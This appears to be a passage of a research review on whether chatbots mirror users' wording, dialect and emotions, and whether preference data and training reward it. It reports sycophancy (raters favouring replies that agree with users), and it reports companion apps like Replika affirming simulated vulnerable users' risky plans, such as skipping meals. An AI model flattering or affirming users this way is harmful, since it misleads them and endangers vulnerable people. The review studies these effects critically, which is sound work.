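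In the Ubuntu chats, the human experts who answered technical questions scored only 0.103 on nouns, less than a quarter of ChatGPT's 0.442, so answering questions doesn't by itself produce a score that high. But messages in the English WildChat sample were about ten times as long on average as those in the Ubuntu sample, which gave ChatGPT many more chances to repeat a noun. Differences in length also lower the users' scores, because someone who types one line in response to several paragraphs can repeat only a few of the nouns in them.

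ChatGPT converged more than its users in all eight languages, on nouns as well as function words, so the pattern is unlikely to be a quirk of English. But the noun lists differ in ways that affect the scores. ChatGPT's highest noun score, 0.590, was in Chinese, where the list includes the words for "diabetes", "coupon" and "photographer". Few answers to a question about diabetes could avoid the word. The Turkish list includes the English words "the", "and" and "for", which are not nouns.

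A more convincing test would count only words that the assistant could easily have replaced. If a user writes "kids", the test would check whether the reply uses "kids" or "children". Lelonkiewicz and colleagues used this approach in their experiments with "eraser" and "rubber", and it would also work on chat logs. It would measure something much closer to the slang in the deadline example, where "cooked" adds nothing to the advice.

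### From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o

Blevins analysed conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Chen and colleagues examined a newer model, GPT-4o, in 1,319 English conversations of at least five exchanges each, taken from a later version of WildChat. For each turn, they calculated how often ten classes of function word appeared and compared these rates with those in the other party's previous turn. They then made the same comparison with a random turn from a different conversation. If GPT-4o's reply is more similar to its own user's message than to another user's, the difference can't be due to features that all chats share.

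The difference was 0.068 for GPT-4o and 0.037 for its users, so the model's was about 1.8 times as large. These figures are almost the same as Blevins's by coincidence, since they measure different things. In both studies, the assistant matches the user more than the user matches the assistant.

GPT-4o adapted most in its first reply (a difference of 0.171). Its adaptation then stayed at a lower, steady level for the next ten turns. Blevins also found no consistent increase or decrease during conversations. An assistant that gradually learned what pleased a particular user should match that user more as the conversation went on, but there is no sign of this in either study. Preference training could still have taught the model to match new users immediately.

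Users changed more slowly. Over a conversation, their use of "I" and "you" moved towards GPT-4o's, but their use of articles and prepositions did not. The overall change was tiny (d = 0.09), and similarity increased in only 50.2% of conversations.

Topic probably accounts for much of the matching here too. Chen and colleagues drew their random turns from conversations on any subject, so a reply about programming may resemble its user's message partly because both are about programming. The matching was strongest in articles and prepositions, which they regard as related to topic. When they broke down the users' results by subject, the difference was about 0.055 in conversations about coding and 0.018 in those that fitted none of their categories. Comparing each reply with messages from other conversations on the same subject would give a better estimate.

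The versions of GPT-4o in the sample date from May to November 2024. OpenAI and other companies have since released several generations of models and changed how they train them, so today's assistants may match their users more or less than those versions did.

### Emotions in companion chats

Function words reveal little about mood. The largest collection of conversations for studying mood comes from *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025), by Chu, Gerard and colleagues. They studied companion chatbots, which companies market as friends or romantic partners, by gathering posts from 2022 and 2023 on Reddit forums about Replika, Character.AI and similar apps. The posts included 39,554 screenshots of conversations. A vision-language model transcribed these with about 90% accuracy, producing more than 30,000 short dialogues averaging five or six turns.

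Another model then scored each turn from 0 to 1 for eight emotions. Chu and colleagues estimated how much a chatbot's score rose with the user's score in the previous turn. In the text, they give slopes from 0.089 for fear to 0.333 for joy, but their table also lists surprise at 0.068. The slope was 0.113 for anger and 0.166 for sadness. All the slopes were statistically significant.

These slopes are small. If a user's anger score rose from 0 to 0.6, the chatbot's would rise by about 0.07 on average. The same rise in joy would raise the chatbot's joy score by 0.2. Companion chatbots therefore matched happy users more than unhappy ones. Overall, they expressed less anger and disgust than users did, more joy and optimism, and slightly more sadness.

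Chu and colleagues also looked at sudden spikes, the first time a user's score for an emotion went above 0.5. For every emotion, the chatbot's next reply scored higher than the chatbot's average. They describe this as amplifying the user's emotion, but the test doesn't compare the reply with the user's message, so a reply could pass while being far calmer than that message. Because the slopes are well below 1, the evidence fits partial matching better than amplification. In seven of the eight emotions, the user was usually the first to reach a high score, which suggests that chatbots followed users.

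There are two further reasons for caution. People post screenshots because something in them is funny, shocking or touching, so ordinary conversations are probably rare in the sample. The scores also don't record who an emotion is aimed at. In one of the paper's examples, a user swears at a chatbot and it screams back in rage. The two turns match in anger, but this is a quarrel, or a role-play of one, not sympathy. An assistant that joins in a user's anger at their boss would get a similar score for very different behaviour.

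### Following a mood without adopting it

A more controlled set of conversations shows more clearly how a general model responds to mood. In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (Heffner, Qin and colleagues, 2025), 334 Americans each had three conversations of about five minutes with GPT-4, on topics such as gratitude, guilt and depression. A separate copy of GPT-4 rated the tone of both sides from 0 (very negative) to 10 (very positive).

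The chatbot's tone followed the participant's, with a slope of 0.59 and an intercept of 3.90. This predicts an average chatbot score of about 5.1, which is neutral, for a participant whose messages averaged 2, and about 8.6 for a participant who averaged 8. The chatbot was therefore less upbeat with gloomy people than with cheerful ones, but it did not sound gloomy. It was more positive than the user in 90% of cases. In the deadline example, its reply would be closer to "That sounds like a hard week" than to "that week is trash".

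Chatbots also influenced users. When Heffner and colleagues followed each conversation message by message, the chatbot's tone predicted the tone of the user's next message about as well as the user's tone predicted the chatbot's (0.35 in both cases). On negative topics, both became more positive as they talked. Some of this may have happened anyway, because people were asked to start with something painful and could then move on. On positive topics, users became slightly less positive, which fits that explanation.

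A chatbot can also approve of what someone says without matching their emotion. Juneja and Lomidze (2026), in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, tested Replika with simulated users. A language model played nine characters who had conditions such as depression or an eating disorder, or who held the beliefs of the misogynistic "incel" community. It talked with Replika in 25 risky scenarios, totaling 1,674 exchanges.

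Replika's replies expressed a narrow range of emotions. Curiosity was the main emotion in 39.8% of them and caring in 20.7%, while anger and disgust each appeared in fewer than 1%. The simulated users most often expressed neutrality, approval, desire or confusion. Yet GPT-5, which labelled the replies, put 90.9% of them in the category "supportive reinforcement and mirroring". In checks, its labels agreed with human labels 84% of the time. Because the category combines support with mirroring, the 90.9% figure does not show how often Replika mirrored users.

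Most of the danger came from replies that affirmed the user. When a simulated user announced a risky intention, 71.8% of the supportive or mirroring replies were harmful. One character with an eating disorder planned not to eat for a day, and Replika promised its support in a caring tone that made the reply no safer. A repeat of the test on Character.AI found a similarly narrow range of emotions and a higher overall rate of harmful replies (35.7%, compared with 15.2% for Replika).

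These results need not conflict with the Reddit screenshots. A chatbot that nearly always sounds curious or caring could still sound slightly angrier when the user is angry, which would be enough to produce a slope of 0.113. The simulated users were also deliberately extreme, and both apps may have changed since 2023. The GPT-4 conversations are more relevant to general assistants, but Heffner and colleagues had given the model special instructions for the task, which may partly explain its balance of sympathy and cheerfulness.

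### Looking for approval in chat logs

Neither Blevins nor Chen and colleagues had users' ratings of the replies, so their results can't show whether anyone liked being matched. Conversation length is a rough substitute. In the GPT-4o conversations, similarity between the two sides had almost no correlation with the number of turns (r = 0.01, p = 0.68). If users enjoyed being matched and stayed longer because of it, a positive correlation would be likely. But a long conversation may also mean the assistant kept failing to solve the problem. Chen and colleagues also excluded everyone who left before the fifth exchange.

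Chu and colleagues examined a different kind of reaction, the comments that other Reddit members left under screenshots of harmful replies. Humour was the most common theme, and many commenters praised the chatbots for going along with something outrageous. This is a kind of approval, but it comes from bystanders who want to be entertained and is little evidence of what the person in the conversation felt.

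In the GPT-4 study, participants reported being happier after talking to the chatbot than a separate group did after writing a journal entry, on nine of the 12 topics. This difference can't be attributed to mirroring, because a journal doesn't reply at all. Within the chatbot group, people reported more happiness when the chatbot had been more positive, even after accounting for their own tone. If that link is causal, a chatbot that matched a gloomy user more closely would leave them less happy. But happiness is not the same as approval, and a user might still give a higher rating to a reply that expressed the same frustration they felt.

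Logs reveal even less about why an assistant mirrors. Blevins notes that the ChatGPT study does not separate the effects of pretraining from those of later training. Chen and colleagues suggest that custom prompts or saved memories, which WildChat doesn't record, may have strengthened the matching in GPT-4o's first replies. In the Replika test, the researchers had set the app to act as a boyfriend or girlfriend, so its constant support may come as much from that role as from anything users had rewarded.

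## Experiments with AI systems that mirror their users

Researchers have tested whether users like being mirrored by building chatbots that mirror people to different degrees and asking those people what they think of them. Most of these experiments also changed something else, such as how warm or formal the chatbot was, which makes it harder to tell whether the mirroring itself affected people's opinions.

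### Reusing the user's words

*Talk to Me on My Level* (Spillner and Wenig, 2021) tested Konrad, a rule-based chatbot that answered questions about films at an imaginary cinema. One version gave fixed replies. Another used the user's own terms, so if someone asked about a film's "story", it replied with "story" rather than "plot". A third also built its answers from the user's sentences, turning "When does the movie start?" into "The movie starts at 20:00", and copied emoji and punctuation. Each version had 25 users, who had to find a film they wanted to watch.

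| Average score | Fixed replies | User's words | User's words and sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload (0 to 100) | 45.6 | 37.0 | 34.4 |
| Frustration (0 to 100) | 54.6 | 36.2 | 38.2 |
| Engagement (1 to 5) | 2.71 | 3.04 | 2.94 |

Compared with fixed replies, reusing users' words significantly reduced frustration and increased engagement, while reusing both their words and sentences significantly reduced workload. But people's opinions of the chatbot, Konrad, such as how friendly, polite or natural it seemed, did not differ notably between the versions.

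This is roughly what Garrod and Pickering's theory predicts. Konrad also failed to answer about 23% of questions properly, so seeing their own terms in the reply may have reassured users that it had understood them, as a diner is reassured when a waitress repeats an order. Users would need this reassurance less from an assistant that rarely misunderstands. The fixed replies were also more repetitive, and Spillner and Wenig suggest that variety or informality, rather than copying, may have made the other versions more engaging.

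McMahon (2026), in *Why Are You Arguing With Me?*, found a similar pattern with a language model. Twenty people each had six short debates with GPT-4o-mini, which argued against their views on topics such as whether 21 should be the legal driving age worldwide. In three debates the model copied the participant's wording and style, and in the other three it avoided them. Participants found the copying version's arguments easier to understand (4.00 out of 5, versus 3.16) and its conversations less mentally demanding (2.11 versus 2.74).

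Copying had no significant effect on trust, which averaged 3.08 out of 5 with copying and 2.79 without. It didn't make the model more persuasive either. On a 100-point scale, opinions moved an average of 5.7 points towards the copying version's position and 7.2 points towards the other version's, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.97). With 20 people, though, the experiment had at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if that difference was about two-thirds of a standard deviation or larger.

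The version that avoided participants' language was also an odd comparison because McMahon, to keep it consistent, had it speak as either an analyst or a policy adviser. The adviser in particular used formal language. Participants may have found the copying version easier to follow because it used plainer words, whether or not those words were their own.

Some older studies favour matching more clearly. *An End-to-End Conversational Style Matching Agent* (2019) cites an experiment in which people liked whichever agent shared their conversational style. It also introduced a voice agent, and Spillner and Wenig report that users trusted this agent more when it matched them. The agent copied the rhythm and melody of speech as well as word choice, so the result may not carry over to text. *Making the case for audience design in conversational AI* (2022) describes a 2015 study by Li and Mao in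 which people found a virtual health adviser more enjoyable and credible when its style resembled theirs.

### A companion that changed its style every turn

Brandt and Wang tested style matching in a companion chatbot called Kagami, which ran on OpenAI's small GPT-4.1-nano model. In June 2025, 162 American adults each chatted with it for ten minutes on any topic they liked. For some, Kagami had one fixed instruction, to be "helpful, friendly, and moderately formal". For the others, a program analysed the function words in the user's last five messages before every reply and wrote a new instruction based on them. If the user wrote informally, for example, the instruction might be to adopt a casual, friendly and social tone. Participants did not know which version they had.

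Brandt and Wang expected the adaptive version of the chatbot to do better, but participants were more satisfied with the fixed one (p = 0.009) and found it more humanlike (p = 0.022) and more personal (p = 0.046). The differences in trust (p = 0.056), engagement (p = 0.072), rapport (p = 0.093) and social presence (p = 0.151) were not significant. Participants also rated the fixed version higher on whether its style seemed to adapt to the way they talked, giving it 4.14 out of 5, compared with 3.74 for the adaptive version (p = 0.003).

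The effect on satisfaction was modest. The paper's abstract gives a d of 0.35, though the test statistic implies about 0.42. Brandt and Wang preregistered the hypotheses and analysis, which makes it less likely that they picked a favorable outcome after seeing the data. But they tested seven outcomes, and none of the three significant results would remain significant after a standard correction for seven tests.

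They call the result an "Adaptation Paradox" and suggest that the adaptive chatbot matched its users better but changed so often that it seemed incoherent. Their measurements only partly support this. Average language style matching did not differ significantly between the versions. Matching fell during conversations with the fixed version and held up better with the adaptive one, but the difference was only about 0.006 per turn on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.06 over ten turns. If the averages were equal, the fixed version must have matched its users slightly better at the start, when users were forming first impressions.

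Participants preferred a chatbot with stable instructions to one whose instructions kept changing, but both mirrored them to a similar degree. The experiment is therefore better evidence that changing instructions make a chatbot less appealing than evidence that mirroring does.

The adaptive version may have failed to match users more closely than the fixed version did because its instructions were crude. The program counted pronouns and articles in detail but then reduced the counts to a few adjectives, and an instruction to sound "casual" doesn't specify how many articles to use. The fixed version was also probably matching its users to some extent without being instructed to, as ChatGPT does in recorded conversations.

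Incoherence is a plausible explanation for the lower ratings, but Brandt and Wang did not test it directly. They asked participants whether the chatbot's style had been consistent, but they report only the answers about adaptation. The changing instructions may instead have made Kagami less friendly at times, for instance with people who wrote tersely. A third group could have helped separate these explanations if the program had chosen a style from each user's first few messages and then kept it. If people preferred this version to the fixed one, it would suggest that they like being matched and that the constant changes were the problem.

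### Friendliness without matching

A chatbot can raise satisfaction by being friendly to everyone. In *Mind the Style*, Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2026) asked 312 people to find an embassy on a map with help from a GPT-4.1 chatbot. One version was warm and encouraging, the other was brief and direct, and neither adapted its style to the user. On a scale from 19 to 133, satisfaction with the conversation averaged 101.9 for the friendly version and 95.9 for the direct one.

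That is a d of 0.36, so a randomly chosen user of the friendly version would be more satisfied than a randomly chosen user of the direct version about 60% of the time. The earlier worked example suggests that training could greatly amplify a preference of that size, but the comparison is rough because separate groups of people gave the ratings and nobody compared two replies.

Friendliness may also have helped people find the embassy, since 76% succeeded with the friendly version and 62% with the direct one. However, the friendly version repeated directions when people seemed confused and sometimes mentioned nearby landmarks, so it may have given more help as well as more warmth. Another 158 people followed written directions without a chatbot and did best.

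Among the chatbot users, finding the embassy did not significantly predict satisfaction once Derner and colleagues accounted for style, gender and how often people used chatbots. This may be because participants never learned whether they had chosen the right building. Real users also often rate advice without knowing whether it was correct, so a pleasant manner could influence their ratings more than it should.

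People might prefer the friendly reply about the deadline because they like friendliness or because it matches how they write. To find out which, a researcher would also have to show both styles of reply to people who write formally and check whether they prefer the formal one.

### Borrowed dialects and slang

Users can hardly miss a chatbot adopting their dialect, though they rarely notice one matching their function words. *Not Like Us, Hunty* (Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues, 2025), the largest of these experiments, recruited 498 speakers of African American English, a variety spoken mainly by Black Americans, and 487 people who use slang from LGBTQ+ communities. Participants watched short videos and answered hard questions about details, such as the colour of a woman's watch. A simulated assistant suggested an answer to each question, and they could accept it or work the answer out themselves.

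Each participant used two assistants, one that wrote standard American English and one that wrote in the participant's dialect or slang. The researchers prepared the replies in advance with GPT-4 and had other people check that the replies sounded like the intended variety. The main analysis covers about 400 people in each group who recognised the intended variety. All the differences listed below were significant.

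| Outcome | Speakers of African American English | Users of LGBTQ+ slang |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting suggestions | Standard English higher (d = 0.12) | No significant difference |
| Trust | Standard English higher (d = 0.19) | No significant difference |
| Satisfaction | Standard English higher (d = 0.20) | No significant difference |
| Frustration | Standard English lower (d = 0.21) | Standard English lower (d = 0.25) |
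| Sense of connection | No significant difference | Slang higher (d = 0.23) |
| Overall preference | Standard English (d = 0.44) | No significant difference |

Basoah and colleagues predicted that both groups would prefer and rely on the assistant that talked like them. The only result that fit their predictions was that slang users felt more connected to the slang assistant, but even they found it more frustrating.

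The participants' comments help explain this. Some were delighted ("I enjoy being called diva!"), and about 32% of comments from slang users expressed positive emotions about the slang assistant. Others felt mocked, or thought slang was out of place in a factual task. One wrote, "Even people who use LGBTQ slang don't talk like that constantly". Several speakers of African American English thought the assistant that used it sounded unnatural, and one objected to a non-Black programmer giving an AI such language.

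None of the participants wrote to the assistants, so the assistants could copy only how people in a group are thought to talk. Giles and colleagues described the same error in nurses who used baby talk with every elderly resident. The experiment shows that people can dislike being addressed as members of a category. They might react differently to a chatbot that picked up a few of their own expressions, particularly if these were ordinary internet slang like "ngl" and not closely tied to an identity.

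Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, used letters, posts and messages by speakers of ten varieties of English. They first measured how many of each variety's distinctive features GPT-3.5 kept in its replies when it wasn't told to imitate them. It kept 78% for standard American English and 72% for standard British English, but only 2% to 16% for the other eight varieties, which included Indian, Jamaican and Scottish English. The model would probably have written standard American English to anyone, so the 78% figure isn't evidence that it was adapting to Americans. Nearly all the British features it kept are also correct in American English.

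Native speakers then rated replies to text in their own variety of English. When the researchers told GPT-3.5 to match the writer's style, raters found its replies 9% more stereotyping, 6% worse at understanding the message and 14% less formal. Ratings of warmth, friendliness and respect did not change significantly. The effects were similar for standard American and British English, so the drawbacks were not limited to stigmatized dialects.

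Raters found GPT-4's imitations 6% warmer and friendlier than GPT-3.5's, but 18% more stereotyping. Fleisig and colleagues did not collect ratings of GPT-4 without imitation, so the extra warmth could have come from better imitation or from a better model. The raters, like many of the contractors who produce preference data, had not written the messages themselves.

Individual reactions varied widely here too. A Nigerian rater was "glad chatgpt is almost thinking and responding like people like me", while a rater from Singapore called one reply's exaggerated Singlish "slightly cringeworthy".

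*Incorporating Different Verbal Cues to Improve Text-Based Computer-Delivered Health Messaging* (2024) cites a finding that multilingual users who switch between languages as they write preferred a chatbot that copied their mix. Such a chatbot would be following a habit visible in the conversation, and its replies may be easier for these users to read. Useful adaptation could account for some or all of their preference.

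### Sympathy and shared feelings

The slangy reply about the deadline also copies the user's gloom, and experiments on wording and dialect don't show whether people like that. *Listening and Mirroring* (Gomez, Khan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing this. Twenty people each had four spoken conversations with a virtual-reality counsellor whose words came from GPT-4o mini. In two conversations, the counsellor was verbally attuned, meaning it acknowledged feelings, offered reassurance and referred back to what the person had said. In the other two, it was neutral and professional. In one conversation of each kind, it also copied the participant's smiles, lowered brows, head tilts and slouching, usually after two to four seconds.

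| Average score | Neither | Copied movement only | Verbal attunement only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 42.0 | 46.8 | 50.9 | 51.7 |
| General positivity | 34.3 | 38.1 | 39.4 | 40.1 |
| Humanness | 7.0 | 8.4 | 7.6 | 8.9 |

Attunement significantly increased perceived empathy (p = 0.013), but its effect on positivity was not significant (p = 0.078). Copied movement had no significant effect on empathy (p = 0.27) or positivity (p = 0.26), and its effect on humanness was borderline (p = 0.052). The test statistics imply that attunement raised perceived empathy by about 0.6 standard deviations of the within-person differences, and copied movement by about 0.25. But the 95% interval for copied movement runs from roughly −0.2 to 0.7, so its effect could have been as large as attunement's, and these results do not establish that words matter more than copied movement.

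When the counsellor wasn't copying participants' movements, it played a default idle animation, and one participant found its lack of movement "off-putting". People may therefore have been responding to a livelier counsellor rather than to being copied. Chartrand and Bargh's photograph experiment has the same weakness.

Gomez and colleagues also found that women gave higher ratings in conversations where the counsellor spent longer copying them, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.62. That analysis used only 16 conversations with eight women. The counsellor could copy a smile only if the participant smiled, and women who already liked the counsellor may have smiled more, which would produce the same correlation even if copying had no effect.

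The attuned counsellor's manner is closer to "That sounds like a hard week" than to "that week is trash", though it included some verbal mimicry. One participant said that the counsellor "used specific words I used" and that this made them feel seen. Like the Polish interviews in parks, the experiment can't show whether people valued the repeated words or the understanding they conveyed.

Gomez and colleagues also cite a study by Liu and Sundar in which people preferred a health chatbot that expressed sympathy or empathy to one that gave unemotional advice. This study also did not test an assistant that shares a user's gloom, which people might dislike even if they like sympathy.

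Research on people suggests that matching negative language could even be harmful. *An End-to-End Conversational Style Matching Agent* describes work in which pairs of people who used negative terms similarly trusted each other less, although pairs who shared more vocabulary in general trusted each other more. Context also seems to matter. In a 2017 study of couples that McMahon cites, closer style matching was associated with less positive emotion when the partners discussed a problem in their relationship, but with more when they discussed one partner's own difficulty. A user complaining about a boss is closer to the second situation. These are all correlations, and distrust may lead people to use more negative words.

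A direct test would give unhappy users the same advice after an opening that shared their gloom, offered calm sympathy or didn't mention their feelings. If users liked the first two openings equally, they would be valuing the recognition of their feelings. If they preferred shared gloom, training on their ratings could teach an assistant to match low moods.

### Liking, trust and reliance

The experiments measured different outcomes, and an effect on one did not guarantee an effect on another. The table compares each mirroring system with the version that did not mirror or mirrored less deliberately.

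| Experiment | What the system copied | Liking or satisfaction | Trust | Acting on what it said |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spillner and Wenig | Words and sentences | No notable difference | Not reported | Not reported |
| McMahon | Words and style | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Brandt and Wang | General style, updated each turn | Lower | No significant difference | Not measured |
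| Basoah and colleagues, African American English | A group's dialect | Lower | Lower | Slightly lower |
| Basoah and colleagues, LGBTQ+ slang | A group's slang | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Gomez and colleagues | Expressions and posture | No significant difference | Not measured | Not measured |

None of these systems significantly increased liking, trust or reliance by mirroring. The only benefits found were lower effort, easier understanding and, for slang users, a stronger sense of connection. These results are evidence against a large, general preference for chatbots that mirror their users. They are much weaker evidence against a small preference for chatbots that copy a user's own words, because the large dialect experiment copied the dialects of groups, and the experiments that copied individuals' words had only 75 and 20 participants.

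Trust is also a poor proxy for influence. In McMahon's debates, participants who trusted the copying version more changed their minds less (a correlation of −0.52), although with 20 people that result may not hold up. Satisfaction was a somewhat better guide in the dialect experiment, where people more satisfied with an assistant accepted more of its suggestions (correlations between 0.29 and 0.44). The approval that developers collect may therefore correlate somewhat with reliance, but neither result shows that one causes the other.

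None of the six comparisons measured compliance by asking for money or a favour, as field experiments on people do. Participants lost nothing by accepting a suggestion about the colour of a watch. Someone deciding whether to buy a product or follow medical advice has more at stake, and a feeling of rapport could matter either more or less to them.

The newest models in these experiments belong to the GPT-4.1 family, released in April 2025, and companies have since released several newer generations. Newer assistants may copy an individual's style more convincingly, which could make mirroring more pleasant or only more noticeable. Each experiment also lasted a single session, so the results can't show whether a mirrored catchphrase becomes endearing or irritating after a month.

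None of these experiments tested the most important remaining combination, which is also one of the simplest: people write a message, then choose between a reply that copies their words and an equally useful reply that does not. This is close to how some developers collect preferences. Researchers would need about 780 independent choices to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 55% preference for the mirrored reply from an even split. If each person made several choices and these tended to go the same way, researchers would need more people to compensate.

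## What preference data reward and what training changes

Researchers have published large collections of people's choices between ordinary chatbot replies. If raters like being mirrored, those choices should favor replies that mirror them, at least slightly, and models trained on the choices should mirror more than they did before training.

### Scores in the PRISM conversations

*Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment* (Kyrychenko, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) analyses PRISM, the collection in which paid participants wrote their own prompts. PRISM covers 21 language models and 1,394 people from 74 countries. Participants saw two to four replies to their opening message and scored each on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers ran the opening prompts and replies of 7,960 English conversations through Perspective, a Google tool that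 estimates the probability that a text is toxic, compassionate, well reasoned and so on. They tested which of these qualities predicted higher scores.

Reasoning and nuance mattered most. When the tool's estimate of these was 10 percentage points higher, the score was about 13% higher. (The paper gives 24%, but it calculates this as a tenth of the effect of going from 0 to 100%, which overstates the effect of small increases in this kind of model.) The same increase in compassion went with a score only about 2% higher and made no detectable difference to which reply ranked first.

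The quality closest to mirroring is Perspective's "affinity" attribute, which covers references to shared interests, motivations or outlooks. It had no clear effect overall, but it predicted higher scores in conversations on topics the participants considered controversial. This could mean that they liked a model that took their side. But Perspective also counts outlooks that the model shares with a third party, so this is weak evidence that agreeing with the user is rewarded.

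Toxic replies scored lower on average, but the penalty was smaller when the user's own prompt was toxic, which is the nearest thing to a reward for matching. Judging by the coefficients (0.244 for the combination, against −0.659 for toxic replies in general), even a prompt that the tool rated as certainly toxic would cancel only about a third of the penalty. These users still seem to have disliked toxic replies, though less than others did.

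There are also simpler explanations than people liking replies that match their own style. Someone who asks for an insulting joke will probably get a reply that the tool labels toxic, and will rate it highly because it does what they asked. Some people may just tolerate coarse language, so they both use it and accept it from others. To separate these explanations from a preference for matching, researchers would have to compare the same person's ratings after rude and polite versions of the same request.

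Toxic replies had lower average scores, but they were more likely to be chosen as the best reply once the analysis adjusted for other qualities, mainly in the controversial conversations. Preference training often uses only the choices, so a model could learn to favour a quality associated with lower average scores. Kyrychenko and colleagues take this mismatch as a sign that recording only the chosen reply loses important detail.

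The models in PRISM already echoed their users. Compassionate prompts tended to get more compassionate replies, and toxic prompts got more toxicity in reply but also more compassion. This makes it harder to tell whether raters reward matching, because if every reply to an angry message is slightly angry, the rater has little opportunity to choose between anger and calm.

### Agreement and informality

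The evidence that people reward agreement is stronger. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) examined existing preference data and found that people were more likely to choose replies that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites this as evidence that human judgments contribute to sycophancy. The replies came from models that are now several generations old, but people's tastes may have changed less.

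For style, however, the data conflict. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) examined seven preference datasets without deciding in advance which qualities to look for. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to represent the differences between paired replies as 32 recurring features, about four of which apply to any one pair. A language model described each feature in words. The researchers then estimated how much each feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred, controlling for length. They excluded questions with objectively correct answers, such as those about mathematics or code.

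On Reddit, informal language and slang raised the win rate by 7 percentage points, which by the paper's definition means that the more informal of two replies wins about 53.5% of the time. Users of LMArena, a website where people vote between two chatbots' answers, also liked an informal, expressive tone. But PRISM's participants disliked it more than any other feature in the comparison across datasets, and Anthropic's crowd workers disliked it too.

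These preferences would push an assistant in opposite directions if we trained on each dataset separately, and might partly cancel out if we mixed the data. People on LMArena, in PRISM and in Anthropic's collection all judged replies to messages they had written themselves, so we can't explain the conflict by whether raters judged their own conversations or strangers'.

These averages don't show whether people like informality or like replies that match their own style. LMArena's users may mostly write casually, whereas PRISM encouraged participants to discuss contentious subjects such as abortion and religion, which many people would do more formally. Both groups could be rewarding replies that sound like them, or each could have a fixed taste unrelated to how its members write. Comparing preferences on formal and casual prompts within each collection would help to separate these explanations.

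Annotators within a single dataset also differ. In Community Alignment, most preferred bulleted lists to paragraphs, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% preferred paragraphs. A reward model that learned only the average preference would score lists higher for that minority too.

### Whether the prompt helps predict the choice

None of these analyses scored how closely each reply resembled the user's message. Movva and colleagues came closest, in a check on their method. They predicted people's choices from embeddings (numerical summaries) of the two replies, then tested whether adding the prompt improved the predictions.

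If people strongly rewarded matching, seeing the prompt should help predict which reply they prefer. They would tend to prefer "you're kinda cooked ngl" after a slangy message and reject it after a formal one, so a predictor that saw only the replies would often be wrong about it. The researchers measured accuracy on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Using the replies alone gave an average of 0.717. Adding the prompt raised this to 0.722, and also allowing the prompt to change the effect of the reply's features raised it to 0.726. The gain was larger on Anthropic's data, from 0.647 to 0.674, but a prompt also shows whether a reply is relevant, so we can't attribute that gain to mirroring.

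The small average gain is evidence against a strong preference for matching, but not against a weak one. Suppose the better-matched reply wins 55% of the time, as in the earlier worked example, and that this is unrelated to the predictor's other inputs. Under standard assumptions, adding information about which reply matched better would raise the score from 0.717 to only about 0.722. A preference large enough to greatly change a model's behaviour in training could therefore have almost no visible effect on this score.

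The prompt might add so little for other reasons. Movva and colleagues point out that replies often reveal what the user asked. For example, a reply that begins by suggesting a trip to Rome for under $1,000 shows the destination and the budget. Embeddings may also capture topic better than tone. A direct test would score how closely each reply resembles the prompt and check whether the closer one was preferred more often than its accuracy, relevance and length would predict.

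### Pretrained models and tuned models

In the study by Blevins and colleagues, finished assistants mostly mirrored less than the pretrained models they came from. We might expect the opposite if preference training strongly rewarded mirroring.

The researchers tested eight models from Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3 families, each in a pretrained and a tuned version. The models took over one speaker's part in existing conversations after at least five turns, so the researchers could compare their replies with what the original speaker had said at the same point. The conversations came from DailyDialog, film scripts and interviews on NPR, the American public radio network.

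The table gives averages for the eight models of each kind, calculated from the published scores.

| Measure and source | Original speakers | Pretrained models | Tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function-word similarity (LSM), DailyDialog | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Function-word similarity (LSM), films | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| Function-word similarity (LSM), NPR | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Words repeated from the previous turn, DailyDialog | 24% | 33% | 27% |
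| Words repeated from the previous turn, films | 24% | 34% | 30% |
| Words repeated from the previous turn, NPR | 41% | 50% | 37% |
| Overlap in proper nouns, DailyDialog | 1.5% | 1.9% | 5.0% |
| Overlap in proper nouns, films | 2.7% | 3.4% | 7.5% |
| Overlap in proper nouns, NPR | 25.8% | 12.1% | 20.3% |

Tuned models repeated fewer of the other speaker's words overall in all three sources, but more of the proper nouns. They matched function words less closely in two of the sources and about equally in the interviews.

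This is evidence against the simplest version of the theory, in which raters enjoy being echoed and training therefore makes assistants echo more. Overall, training after pretraining made these models repeat less. Blevins and colleagues suspect that the convergence comes from pretraining. The rise in proper nouns also fits approval-seeking poorly. Repeating the name of a person or a hotel can keep a reply on topic, and Movva and colleagues found that people prefer direct, on-topic replies in every collection they studied.

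Part of the drop in function-word similarity may reflect the tuned model's general habits rather than less adaptation. The tuned version of the largest Gemma uses conjunctions more often than the pretrained version or the original speakers do. In one DailyDialog exchange, a speaker says that the medicine is "over there on that shelf". The pretrained version answers "Thank you." The tuned version answers "Great. And how much is a bottle of 200?" Because the first speaker used no conjunction, the "And" makes the tuned reply a worse match. The study's random baseline consists of lines that people wrote, so it doesn't remove habits like this one. Comparing each reply with the same model's replies in other conversations would remove them.

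The comparison also can't separate the effect of preference training from that of the instruction tuning that usually comes before it. Suppose a pretrained model scores 0.57 for function-word similarity, instruction tuning on examples in a neutral style lowers the score to 0.51, and preference training then raises it to 0.53. Someone who saw only the first and last scores would conclude that tuning reduced mirroring and miss that preference training increased it.

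The task is also unusual for an assistant. The researchers asked each model to continue a conversation in which nobody was asking for help, and they limited its output to 40 tokens (words or pieces of words). On most measures, both kinds of model imitated the earlier lines of the character they were playing more closely than the other speaker's, just as people are consistent with themselves. An assistant answering a user's first message usually has no earlier lines of its own to imitate.

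### Agreement before and after preference training

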